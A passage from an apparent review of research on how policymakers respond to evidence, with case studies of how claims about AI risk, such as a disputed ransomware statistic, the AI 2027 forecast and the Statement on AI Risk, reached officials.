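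The most likely explanation, given the other studies, is that Bergan's officials had no striking effect size to distract them. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. These politicians treated correlations, imprecise estimates and convenience samples (made up of whoever was easiest to reach) as less informative. But a majority still treated unreliable evidence as informative, and when the effects were large, good and bad evidence persuaded them equally. More professionalised politicians did no better.

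Municipal officials in Brazil also paid attention to sample size before they knew a study's results. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) gave 764 officials, most of them mayors, lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. The officials could exchange some of the tickets for the findings of a study on early childhood programmes. Before deciding, they learned only where the study had taken place and how many children it had covered. They offered the equivalent of about $36 on average, and more for larger studies. Nakajima's officials also preferred larger samples and chose between studies without seeing any findings.

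The Brazilian officials also changed their beliefs more after seeing the results of a large study than those of a small one, though rough calculations by Hjort and colleagues suggest that the difference should have been greater. Of those who said they preferred large studies, 59% gave statistical precision as a reason. About a quarter of participants did not change their beliefs at all.

Policymakers' existing opinions can limit how much even strong evidence persuades them. In Bergan's experiment, conservative officials found strong evidence on cash assistance less convincing than others did. On rent control, they were more likely than others to find weak evidence convincing, but the gap disappeared when the evidence was strong. The groups are small. The 232 people each read about two policies, which leaves about 58 readers for each combination of policy and evidence strength, before dividing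 them by ideology.

Good Authority's *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* describes an experiment in which Danish politicians relied more on their prior attitudes when they received more evidence. A sample of 1,000 Danish citizens behaved similarly. A long technical appendix might therefore give a hostile legislator more to argue with.

### Uncertainty and good news

A reader who takes evidence seriously should learn more from a precise study than from an imprecise one. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) measured how well officials do this. Its 400 participants came from workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were researchers and staff of aid organisations.

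Participants spread probabilities over the possible effects of a programme to raise school enrolment, then saw the results of two hypothetical studies, and then gave new probabilities. Some saw wide confidence intervals, some narrow ones and some none. Vivalt and Coville compared the answers with Bayes' rule, which for beliefs and results that follow a bell curve gives

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate), where k = v² / (v² + s²).

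Here v is the standard deviation of the official's original belief and s is the standard error of the study. The weight k is close to 1 for a precise study and close to 0 for a very imprecise one.

Suppose an official expects enrolment to rise by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2, and a study finds a rise of 4. If the study's standard error is 1, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 6. The official should give the study's finding a weight of 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, which raises the estimate to 3.6. If the standard error is 4, the interval runs from about −4 to 12, the weight is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, and the estimate should rise only to 2.4. An official who pays too little attention to the intervals might estimate 3.2 after the precise study and 2.8 after the imprecise one.

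Participants made this kind of error, which Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect. They also changed their beliefs more when a result was better than they had expected than when it was worse by the same amount. Together, the two biases could lead participants to expect an effect almost 10% larger than someone who followed Bayes' rule from the same starting point would. Participants were also too certain, with 95% ranges 31% narrower than the rule would justify. The evidence for the bias towards good news is less secure than the evidence for variance neglect, because Hjort's team found little sign of that bias when they looked for it among the Brazilian officials.

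Policymakers were initially more optimistic about the programmes than researchers were, and more confident, although they knew less about them. Their biases did not differ significantly from the researchers', so the researchers' training did not obviously protect them from bias. But the comparison included fewer than a hundred policymakers and could have missed a moderate difference.

Variance neglect and the halo effect could make each other worse. Vivalt and Coville note that small studies are more likely to overestimate a programme's effect. An official who is drawn to large effects and pays little attention to the intervals around them will tend to favour the programmes whose results are most exaggerated.

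Participants also responded more appropriately to a sample size than to the equivalent confidence interval. Adding the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the possible values, made them more responsive to new information. In the earlier experiments on trust, lay readers noticed that a figure had a range but took little account of its width. An author who wants officials to notice that a result is imprecise may therefore do better to write "the study covered 40 people" than to give only an interval.

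### Decision aids, explanations and labels

If presentation can distract officials from a study's substance, it might also help them use that substance. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested two decision aids with high-ranking federal employees from 22 American agencies. The employees read about six hypothetical programmes and gave the highest cost at which they would fund each one. The programmes differed in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted, and whether they changed the outcome that mattered or only a step towards it.

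Toma and Bell measured the employees' sensitivity to impact as an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in a programme's value when its impact rises by 1%. If employees valued programmes in proportion to their impact, the elasticity would be 1. It was 0.33, so they would value a programme with ten times the impact only about 2.1 times as much. Among 500 members of the American public, the elasticity was 0.21, so they would value a programme with ten times the impact only about 1.6 times as much.

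One aid showed two similar programmes side by side and raised the employees' elasticity by 0.26. The other, an "impact calculator", raised it by 0.20 by converting the total cost into an annual cost per person, a sum the employees could have done themselves. A tenfold increase in impact would raise the value they placed on a programme by a factor of about 3.9 with the first aid and 3.4 with the calculator. When the public used both aids together, the improvement roughly doubled.

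An elasticity below 1 isn't always a mistake. As Toma and Bell point out, an official may gain something from launching a programme regardless of how many people it reaches. But such preferences can't fully explain the low elasticity, because the aids raised it without giving employees any reason to care more about impact. Employees who felt more certain of their valuations were also more sensitive to impact, which suggests that the low elasticity was partly due to the difficulty of the task.

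These employees gave impact too little attention, while Spohn's officials gave it more than anything else. The format probably explains the difference. Spohn's tables put the effect on its own line and showed the two programmes side by side, whereas the employees in Toma and Bell's study had to combine several features to see how much a programme achieved.

Neither aid helps anyone judge the quality of a study, since Toma and Bell did not vary the methods behind their figures. An aid that makes impact easier to compare could make a large effect from a poor study more appealing. To counter the halo effect, an aid would have to make methods as easy to compare as impact.

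A short explanation of how researchers reached a finding may lead policymakers to give it more weight. In a second experiment, Nakajima asked education officials to predict how charter schools had affected mathematics scores in an unnamed city, which was Boston. Some officials then saw predictions from other officials, and some saw estimates from researchers. Officials changed their predictions more in response to the researchers, but the change was large and lasting only among those who also read a short, accessible account of how the researchers had reached their estimate. Six weeks later, the average official gave nearly 20% weight to the research and about 80% to their original belief.

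In the experiment, a plain explanation of the method increased the influence of the research. The experiment doesn't show whether a plain explanation of a weak study would have reduced that study's influence. Officials might take any clear account of a method as a sign that the work was sound.

*Evaluating use of evidence in US state governments* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a conjoint experiment in which an "evidence-based" rating led civil servants in three American states to prefer evidence with higher internal validity. In a summary of the work, Carter, Cheng and colleagues report that officials were 22% more likely to support a programme that had both rigorous research and the label. That figure combines the two, so it does not isolate the label's effect. The label is also a presentation cue. It spares officials from judging a study's design themselves, but it is only as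 reliable as the people who award it, and lobbyists can apply it to anything.

Officials can also learn to judge evidence themselves. In *Increasing Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, Pereira and Zelizer offered training to local elected officials in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and randomly assigned those who registered to a half-day course on collecting and evaluating evidence or to a placebo course. The evidence course improved officials' statistical literacy and increased their demand for evidence. The participants had all signed up for training, so less interested colleagues might learn less.

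Christensen and Moynihan gave people policy information to evaluate and required them to write an argument for their answer. This requirement led members of the public to rely less on their existing attitudes, but it led politicians to rely on them more. Cruz and Lombrozo found that making lay readers explain a phenomenon themselves cut the appeal of empty jargon by about half. Asking for explanations may not have the same effect on a politician who already has a position to defend.

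### Numeracy and overconfidence

Officials need some grasp of probability to use a sample size or an interval. *Behind the numbers*, by Masters, reports a poll of 101 British members of parliament that the Royal Statistical Society commissioned in the winter of 2021–22. When asked for the probability of getting two heads from two tosses of a fair coin, 52% correctly answered 25%, compared with 40% of the 97 members polled in 2011. Both samples were small, and the plausible ranges are 41% to 61% for the later poll and 30% to 51% for the earlier one. In the later poll, 64% could calculate the mean of five rolls of a die.

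A harder question described a virus test that gives a positive result to one in 1,000 uninfected people. Members had to say how likely someone who tests positive is to be infected. Only 16% correctly answered that they did not have enough information.

The answer depends mainly on how common the virus is. Suppose the test detects every infection and a million people take it. If one person in 10,000 has the virus, there will be 100 true positives and about 1,000 false ones, so someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of being infected. If one person in 10 has it, there will be 100,000 true positives and 900 false ones, and the chance is about 99%. A figure such as "one in 1,000" is exact and sounds reassuring, but it isn't enough to answer the question. A member who can't tell what other information is needed will also have trouble spotting what a policy brief leaves out.

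Overconfidence is a separate weakness, and it also affects people who handle probabilities for a living. Jeffrey Friedman, who also worked on the 2017 study of numeric probabilities in national security, has since collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries who were attending four military colleges. In most groups more than 90% took part, so these results are far less vulnerable to self-selection than Spohn's. Each official was given 30 to 40 statements about world affairs and estimated the chance that each was true.

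Friedman (2025) reports in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that when officials gave a statement a 90% chance in numbers, it was true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.250 they would have scored by answering 50% to every question. The officials did have some knowledge, since the statements they rated more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit. A comparison group of 775 people recruited online was about equally overconfident. Officials who answered in phrases were also clearly overconfident, and statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

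Before the survey, Friedman gave some officials a short text, which they spent two minutes reading on average. It told them that earlier participants had been overconfident, showed a chart of the errors and explained that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. Officials who read it had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who had not (lower is better). Greater caution accounted for 91% of the improvement, so the training did little to help officials tell true statements from false ones. Even with the training, their average was worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. Friedman could survey each person only once, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts.

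Officials also tended to favor whichever claim the question stated. Friedman asked half of a group for the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions of this kind, the total averaged 110%, so a claim gained about five percentage points because the question stated it rather than its opposite.

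Here too, wording changed officials' beliefs while the evidence stayed the same, and the wording didn't need to be technical. Friedman recommends that analysts compare several explanations instead of asking how likely one of them is. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, but the tubes were for conventional rockets. Comparing the two explanations might have made that error less likely.

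### From survey answers to policy

All these experiments measured beliefs, ratings or hypothetical recommendations, but Hjort's team also measured action. They randomly invited about half of 1,818 Brazilian mayors to a 45-minute session on research into reminder letters, which had increased tax payment in several randomised trials. About 38% of those invited attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities whose mayors were not invited used such letters. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used them by 10 percentage points, and the average gain across all invited mayors' municipalities was about 4 points.

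Reminder letters are cheap and simple, and the session may also have worked by bringing tax collection to the mayors' attention. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a direct recommendation without any evidence might have had a similar effect. Their experiment therefore shows that presenting research can change policy, but not that the quality of the research was the reason.

Larger programmes may respond less to research. Rao (2024) matched 128 evaluations of conditional cash transfers in Latin America and the Caribbean with later spending on the same programmes. These transfers are payments to families that meet requirements such as sending their children to school. Spending did not rise more when results were bigger, more statistically significant, more surprising or more positively framed. In a survey, by contrast, a large effect was worth 28 points. Officials in a survey can recommend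 whatever they like, but a single study has much less room to influence a real budget.

Advice from a trusted person may matter more to policymakers than the size or quality of a result. In a choice experiment by Vivalt, Coville and Kc, in *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, policymakers would accept a programme whose effect on enrolment was 5 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended it. That is larger than the average effect of conditional cash transfers on enrolment, which was 4.4 points across 36 estimates that Vivalt and Coville had used as a benchmark.

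## How AI risk claims have fared with policymakers

Few of the experiments on presentation involved real officials, and fewer involved claims about AI. The field experiment by Schiff and Schiff comes closest to doing both. In it, state legislators showed about as much interest in emails about AI policy that told a story as in emails that gave expert information. The rest of the evidence comes from tracing what officials did with individual claims about AI risk.

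### Stories and expert information

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to send US state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random, inviting them to a webinar that December. Their article for the London School of Economics describes the emails. Some legislators received a narrative, such as the growing competition between the United States and China, or the arrest of Robert Williams, whom a facial recognition system had wrongly identified. Others received neutral facts about AI, with fact sheets. The control group received only some background on the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also differed in whether they stressed the economic and geopolitical side of AI or its social and ethical side.

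Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and narratives raised it by 34%, though the London School of Economics article gives 30% for narratives. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. They had expected expertise to matter more, because AI is technical and governments often set up task forces and fellowships to bring in experts on it. Legislators of both parties were as interested in ethical issues as in economic ones.

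Both percentages are increases relative to the control group, so they don't show how many offices responded. The table shows what these increases would mean if a hypothetical 3% or 10% of the control group had engaged. It assumes the 7,300 offices were split evenly, with about 2,430 receiving each type of message.

| Control group's rate | Control | Expert information | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
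| 3% | 73 offices | 93 offices | 98 offices |
| 10% | 243 offices | 311 offices | 326 offices |

At the lower rate, only five more offices would have responded to narratives than to expert information, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A reader who sees "34%" without the base rate may think that a third of legislators responded.

The experiment's strengths for this question are that it tested actual legislative offices, which did not have to respond, and that every email came from the same organisation, so differences in the sender's prestige cannot explain the result. But it did not test technical framing, because a neutral, factual email need not contain jargon or equations. The story of a wrongful arrest and the fact sheet about AI also contained different information.

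Clicks and registrations also measure attention rather than support, and the two can move in opposite directions. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories about early childcare could undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies.

Schiff and Schiff ran the experiment about a year before the release of ChatGPT, when many offices had never dealt with AI. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws engaged significantly more, whichever type of message they received. Those in better-resourced legislatures also engaged more. Introductory emails of either type may become less effective as legislatures gain experience with AI.

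Later research on officials and AI has mostly used surveys. *How new issues become polarized* (2025) combines a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares the views of 1,100 local Canadian politicians with those of 5,510 of their constituents. These studies help show what officials believe about AI and how parties come to disagree about it, but they don't show how the wording of a claim changes an official's mind.

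### The limits of case studies

The four claims below differ in form: a percentage with two decimal places, a forecast from a computer simulation, a large count from a laboratory exercise, and a plain sentence. For each, we can ask what evidence supported it, which policymakers used it, whether anyone corrected it, and what else could explain its success or failure.

Cases like these cannot separate the effect of framing from the effects of the source's prestige, timing or politics, because nobody assigned the wording at random. The sample is also biased, because a claim that every office ignored usually leaves no public record. Four well-known claims can show that a particular framing is not necessary for success or does not guarantee it, but not how much the framing contributed.

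Politics alone can explain much of how AI risk claims fare with policymakers. According to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026), Democratic state lawmakers use a private group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators" to share and adapt bill language and compare notes on industry lobbying. Political groups that want lighter regulation are spending record sums against state candidates who support tougher rules. A legislator in that chat might sponsor a bill because a trusted colleague sent her the text, without reading a brief on the risk it addresses.

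### A ransomware figure with two decimal places

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks to criminal groups that used AI. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, which sells an AI-driven platform for measuring cyber risk.

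The percentage is correctly calculated from 2,272 attacks out of 2,811, but it is hard to decide which attacks belong in each total. The authors gave no test for whether a group was "AI-enabled", and they included every attack by the groups they counted as such. If a gang had used a chatbot to edit one email, all of its attacks that year could have been counted as AI-enabled.

The paper also describes the 2,811 attacks as all the ransomware events recorded in 2023 and 2024, but 2,811 is exactly the 2024 total for the ten groups in its table headed "Top 10 AI Associated Ransomware Threat Actors". The 2,272 attacks are those by eight of these groups, excluding Play and Medusa. The famous percentage therefore seems to be those eight groups' share of attacks by ten supposedly AI-associated groups, not of all ransomware attacks.

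Elsewhere, the paper attributes almost 80% of all ransomware attacks to the ten groups. If so, the full total would be about 3,500 (2,811 / 0.8), and the eight groups' share would be about 65%.

The result also depends on accepting the label for each group. For four of the eight, including LockBit, the largest, the paper cites advisories from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) points out that none of these advisories mention AI. For Akira, another of the eight, the source was an article whose title described the group as "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, but the attacks in question took place in 2024. The table uses the paper's own counts to show how the percentage changes with the classification.

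| Groups counted as using AI | Attacks | Share of 2,811 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten in the table | 2,811 | 100.00% |
| The eight behind the published figure | 2,272 | 80.83% |
| Those eight without LockBit | 1,457 | 51.83% |
| Those eight without the four that rest on CISA advisories | 565 | 20.10% |
| FunkSec alone | 74 | 2.63% |

The percentage's second decimal place is finer than the effect of a single attack, which would change the figure by about 0.04 points. A different decision about LockBit would change it by 29 points, and the real uncertainty covers most of the scale. Reporting two decimal places is therefore false precision, but rounding to "about 81%" would have left the classification just as doubtful.

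The paper's other examples should also have made readers cautious. The paper described WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware attack, as AI-powered because it spread by itself. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Ransomware Threat Outlook 2025 to 2027* (2025) gives the simpler explanation that WannaCry exploited a flaw in Microsoft software on computers whose owners had not installed an update. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper also listed Emotet, which had not existed for years.

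The figure still spread through the trade press, where its meaning changed. The body of the paper attributed the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", which leaves open whether AI played any part in a given attack. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that 80.83% of the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence". TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* made the same change with the rounded figure. The paper's subtitle had already called 80% of ransomware attacks "AI-Driven", so the journalists were not solely to blame. The figure also spread in its rounded form, so the decimals were not essential to its spread.

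MIT took the paper, dated 10 April 2025, offline at the end of October, more than six months later, after Beaumont and other specialists had criticised it. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, a note on the site said that the authors were updating it in response to recent reviews. Siegel said that its main points were that criminals were using AI more, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. The second point is hard to reconcile with a measurement to two decimal places. MIT also gave its blog post about the paper a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

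No official body is known to have cited the figure, though a private memo could have used it. At least one agency could have cited it but apparently did not. The Canadian outlook relied on information available up to 4 September 2025, almost five months after the paper came out and before MIT withdrew it. The Canadian analysts list ways criminals use language models, such as developing malware and negotiating with victims, and judge that some "will almost certainly adopt AI capabilities". They give no percentage of attacks, and their endnotes do not include the MIT paper. The endnotes do include the Check Point report on FunkSec that Siegel and colleagues used, so the Canadian analysts drew a more modest conclusion from some of the same material.

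The figure was exact, was associated with a famous university and received months of favourable coverage, yet it had no visible effect on policy. One explanation is that specialised agencies have their own incident data and can recognise an implausible claim. Another is that six months is a short time for a statistic to reach official documents. Companies may have been more receptive to the claim. Gooding describes a survey of 1,100 security leaders, sponsored by the security firm CrowdStrike, in which 38% named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. Readers who already feared such attacks may have needed little persuading, even without an exact figure.

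Officials do cite other claims about AI and hacking. At a hearing in December 2025, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, referred to a report by the AI company Anthropic on Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used AI. He said the report showed "just how rapidly changes in technology can impact cybersecurity" (Thompson, 2025, *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson*). The report described a particular campaign rather than giving a percentage of all attacks. But it also concerned China, came from a leading AI developer and was only weeks old, and any of these could explain why he chose it.

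### The AI 2027 timeline model

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research, quickly surpass human abilities and, in one of its two endings, kill almost everyone. The supplements published with it include a simulation of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of the best engineers at an AI company faster and more cheaply.

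Part of the *AI 2027* simulation relied on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of software tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for them. This "time horizon" had been doubling every few months. If each doubling takes the same time, growth is exponential. In many of the simulated futures, however, *AI 2027* assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

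That assumption has a large effect. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the second takes 4.5 and the third 4.05, so that n doublings take

5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The total never exceeds 50 months, however large n becomes, so the time horizon becomes infinite within about four years wherever it starts. The table uses these illustrative figures to compare two starting points, with a target task of about 1,000 hours, or roughly half a working year.

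| Time horizon at the start | Doublings needed | Equal doublings of 5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 1 minute | 16 | 80 months | 41 months |

Starting from a horizon sixty times shorter delays the result by two and a half years if every doubling takes the same time, but by only eight months if each doubling takes less time than the last. The measured horizon makes the forecast look empirical, but it affects the result much less than the assumption about acceleration does.

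In June 2025, a critic who writes under the name titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that the forecasters had not adequately justified their accelerating curve from data or theory. Titotal also found mismatches between the simulation's code and its written description. A chart that the forecasters had used to publicise the forecast did not show a curve from the model.

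Eli Lifland, who had worked on the simulation, accepted several of these points and corrected the published material, but he defended the acceleration. He argued that an AI that can do any task a person can do, however long, has in effect an unlimited time horizon, which ordinary exponential growth never reaches. This is a reasonable argument that growth must speed up at some point, but it gives much less support to any particular rate, such as 10% per doubling, or to the assumption that the speed-up has already begun.

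In December 2025 the team released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had, mainly because the team now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. A change of three years in eight months indicates how uncertain the original date was. The team had not hidden this uncertainty. Even when they published the scenario, some members thought 2027 was earlier than the most likely date, and the supplements gave wide ranges, although the title included the year.

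AI has advanced very quickly since then, and the original forecast may prove more accurate than its critics expected. That would count in favour of the authors' judgement, but it would not show that the curve was well supported in April 2025, because a forecast can come true for reasons its model left out.

The best-known official to read Kokotajlo's paper was Vice President JD Vance, who told *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. He did not commit to the slowdown that Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought might be necessary.

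The simulation may have had little to do with Vance's interest. Most people read the story itself, which needs no mathematics and centres on a race with China that already worried American officials. Kokotajlo was also known for leaving OpenAI over safety concerns. The supplements could still have helped indirectly, by giving journalists and aides the impression, even if they never opened them, that careful modelling supported the story.

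### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

In March 2022, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described an exercise in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* at a small American company where some of them worked. The company used AI to search for new medicines, and its software normally avoided toxic compounds. For a Swiss conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons, they changed the software to search for toxic compounds instead. In under six hours, it generated 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' threshold. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted would be at least as toxic.

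The evidence for the narrow claim is good, since the researchers ran the software and it produced the candidates. It also came up with known weapons, which is some sign that its scores tracked something real. But the team did not make or test any of the new molecules, so it is unknown how many were dangerous. The exercise also did not show that AI had made an attack easier. Toxic chemicals already exist, and someone who wanted to use one would still have to produce and handle it.

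The figure of 40,000 depends on the chosen threshold and on how long the computer ran. At the same rate, a full day would have produced about 160,000 candidates without making the threat four times as great. The count is relevant to how quickly software can propose molecules, but almost irrelevant to how likely an attack is. A policymaker who hears only "40,000 chemical weapons in six hours" could easily miss this distinction, because the phrase leaves out that the molecules were only predicted candidates.

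In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed the paper among the references in its guidance on the risks of generative AI. The guidance includes the paper's general concern that specialised design tools could increase people's ability to design dangerous chemicals and organisms, but leaves out its most memorable number, the count of 40,000.

The paper needed no retraction because it described the exercise as a thought experiment carried out on a computer. Any correction would have to address people who retold the exercise as proof of a working weapon.

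Several things besides the number could explain why people remembered the exercise. A respected journal published it, and the researchers seemed credible because they were warning about their own tool and had little to gain from the publicity. It also makes a good story, since well-meaning scientists reversed one setting and were alarmed by the result. Schiff and Schiff's experiment suggests that stories are at least as good as expert information at getting legislators' attention, and this paper offered both. It appeared before ChatGPT's release, so it was one of the few concrete examples available when governments began to ask in 2023 how AI might help people make weapons.

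### A one-sentence warning

The most widely quoted of the four claims is the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence of 22 words begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It has no technical features such as jargon, equations, dates or probabilities.

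The statement also offers no evidence beyond its list of signatories, which included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their agreement is some evidence for a reader who cannot evaluate the technical arguments, because they knew the technology well and several of them were warning about their own products. But a signature does not show how a person reached a conclusion, and people who sign the same sentence may disagree about how large the risk is.

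Political leaders responded quickly to the statement. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said the next day that his government was looking at it very carefully. In June, António Guterres, the secretary-general of the United Nations, referred to scientists and experts who had declared AI a threat on a par with nuclear war. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence out in her annual address to the European Parliament. A sentence that short is easy to repeat accurately, unlike a simulation or a table of attacks. It could also be copied from a website into a speech without changing its meaning, unlike the ransomware figure.

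The statement recommended a priority and only implied that the risk was real, so fact-checkers had nothing to correct. Critics instead objected to the priority. Some argued that talk of extinction distracted governments from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination, and that it suited AI companies to describe their products as immensely powerful.

The statement shows that a claim about AI risk can reach the highest levels of government without technical framing, but not that plain wording works better, because the statement had advantages that few policy briefs could match. Its signatories were famous, and its comparison with nuclear war was bound to make headlines. It also appeared six months after ChatGPT made AI a daily news story and six days after Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sunak announced in June that Britain would host a summit on AI safety,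 but he might have done so without the statement.

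## Whether AI risk should be stated in numbers

The *Statement on AI Risk* contains no probability, but many people who warn about AI give one. An advocate might tell a legislator that researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction. However readers react to that figure, forecasters, computer scientists and political scientists disagree about whether anyone knows enough about extinction for a percentage to justify a law.

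### The case against extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a government that limits people's freedom because of a probability must be able to explain where that probability came from. They give the example of someone announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, which would lead everyone to ask for the evidence. They hold that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a reliable model or a record of good forecasts, and that none of these is available for extinction by AI.

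Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always takes judgement, but for car accidents a different choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction by AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these includes people building a superintelligent machine or losing control of one, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know about.

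A good model can help estimate the risk of an event that has never happened. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can use physics to estimate what size would cause a global disaster. The closest equivalent models for AI assume that a human-level system would need about as much computation as a brain. That assumption is much less well supported than the asteroid estimates, and it has no bearing on whether people would stay in control of such a system.

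Narayanan and Kapoor think a good record of forecasting events such as elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, which they consider as remote from those events as alien landings are. They also say that ordinary scoring hardly penalises people who exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and when a rare event fails to happen, an answer of 1% adds just 0.0001 to the Brier score. They calculate that the first forecaster would need to make about a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better than the second.

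The figure of a trillion questions assumes that the two forecasters answer different ones. If they answered the same questions, with the other assumptions unchanged, about 80,000 would be enough, or about 800 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Exaggeration is therefore easier to detect than the essay suggests. But nobody has hundreds of settled questions about events that resemble extinction, so the objection about track records still applies.

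Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the guesses to be too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons the guesses might be too low, arguing that whoever proposes restrictions bears the burden of proof. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) develops this into a case for making society more resilient.

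Their essay also forecasts that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This is a judgement about probabilities with no reference class or tested model behind it. As one reader commented under the essay, uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument.

### The case for numbers

The alternative to a number is usually a vague word, and people can agree on a word while disagreeing about the risk. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) describes how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in 1961 that the planned Bay of Pigs invasion had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The officer who wrote the phrase meant it as a warning, and later put the odds at about three in ten. The commandant of the Marine Corps took it to mean that the plan should work, and Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed the plan.

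Numbers can also mislead. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of catastrophe at only 15%, and experts were bewildered that she counted this as optimism. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that experts turn vague fears into percentages, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. But Khan's figure at least showed that her optimism differed from other people's, which was not clear from the word alone.

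In 2011, President Obama asked his advisers how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. Their answers ran from 30% to 95%, and Obama later complained that the figures had disguised the uncertainty. Friedman thinks the advisers needed to separate probability from confidence, meaning how sound the basis for their estimates was. Someone can give 50% for a coin toss with high confidence and 50% for an unfamiliar election with almost none. On this view, an author who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% should also state how weak the basis for that estimate is.

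A further argument is that policymakers cannot avoid probabilities by leaving them out. Suppose that a safety rule would cost $1 billion and would cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth. If only money matters, the rule is worth having when

p × 0.1 × $100 billion > $1 billion, or p > 10%,

where p is the chance of the disaster without the rule. A government that rejects the rule for costing too much is acting as if p were below 10%, even if nobody writes that down. The sum also shows how exact an estimate needs to be. Estimates of 15% and 40% lead to the same decision, while 5% and 15% do not.

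This argument is harder to apply to extinction because the loss is so large. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.01%, and people are very bad at telling such small probabilities apart. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the result to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes even a tiny chance of it decisive.

Forecasting researchers make fairly modest claims for their numbers. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, pointed out in an interview that speakers at congressional hearings already assume the risks are big enough to matter but rarely say how big (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). He said of the experts' and forecasters' estimates, "They might both be wrong, but we can at least start from here". He also accepted that policymakers find it hard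 to rely on an unexplained number.

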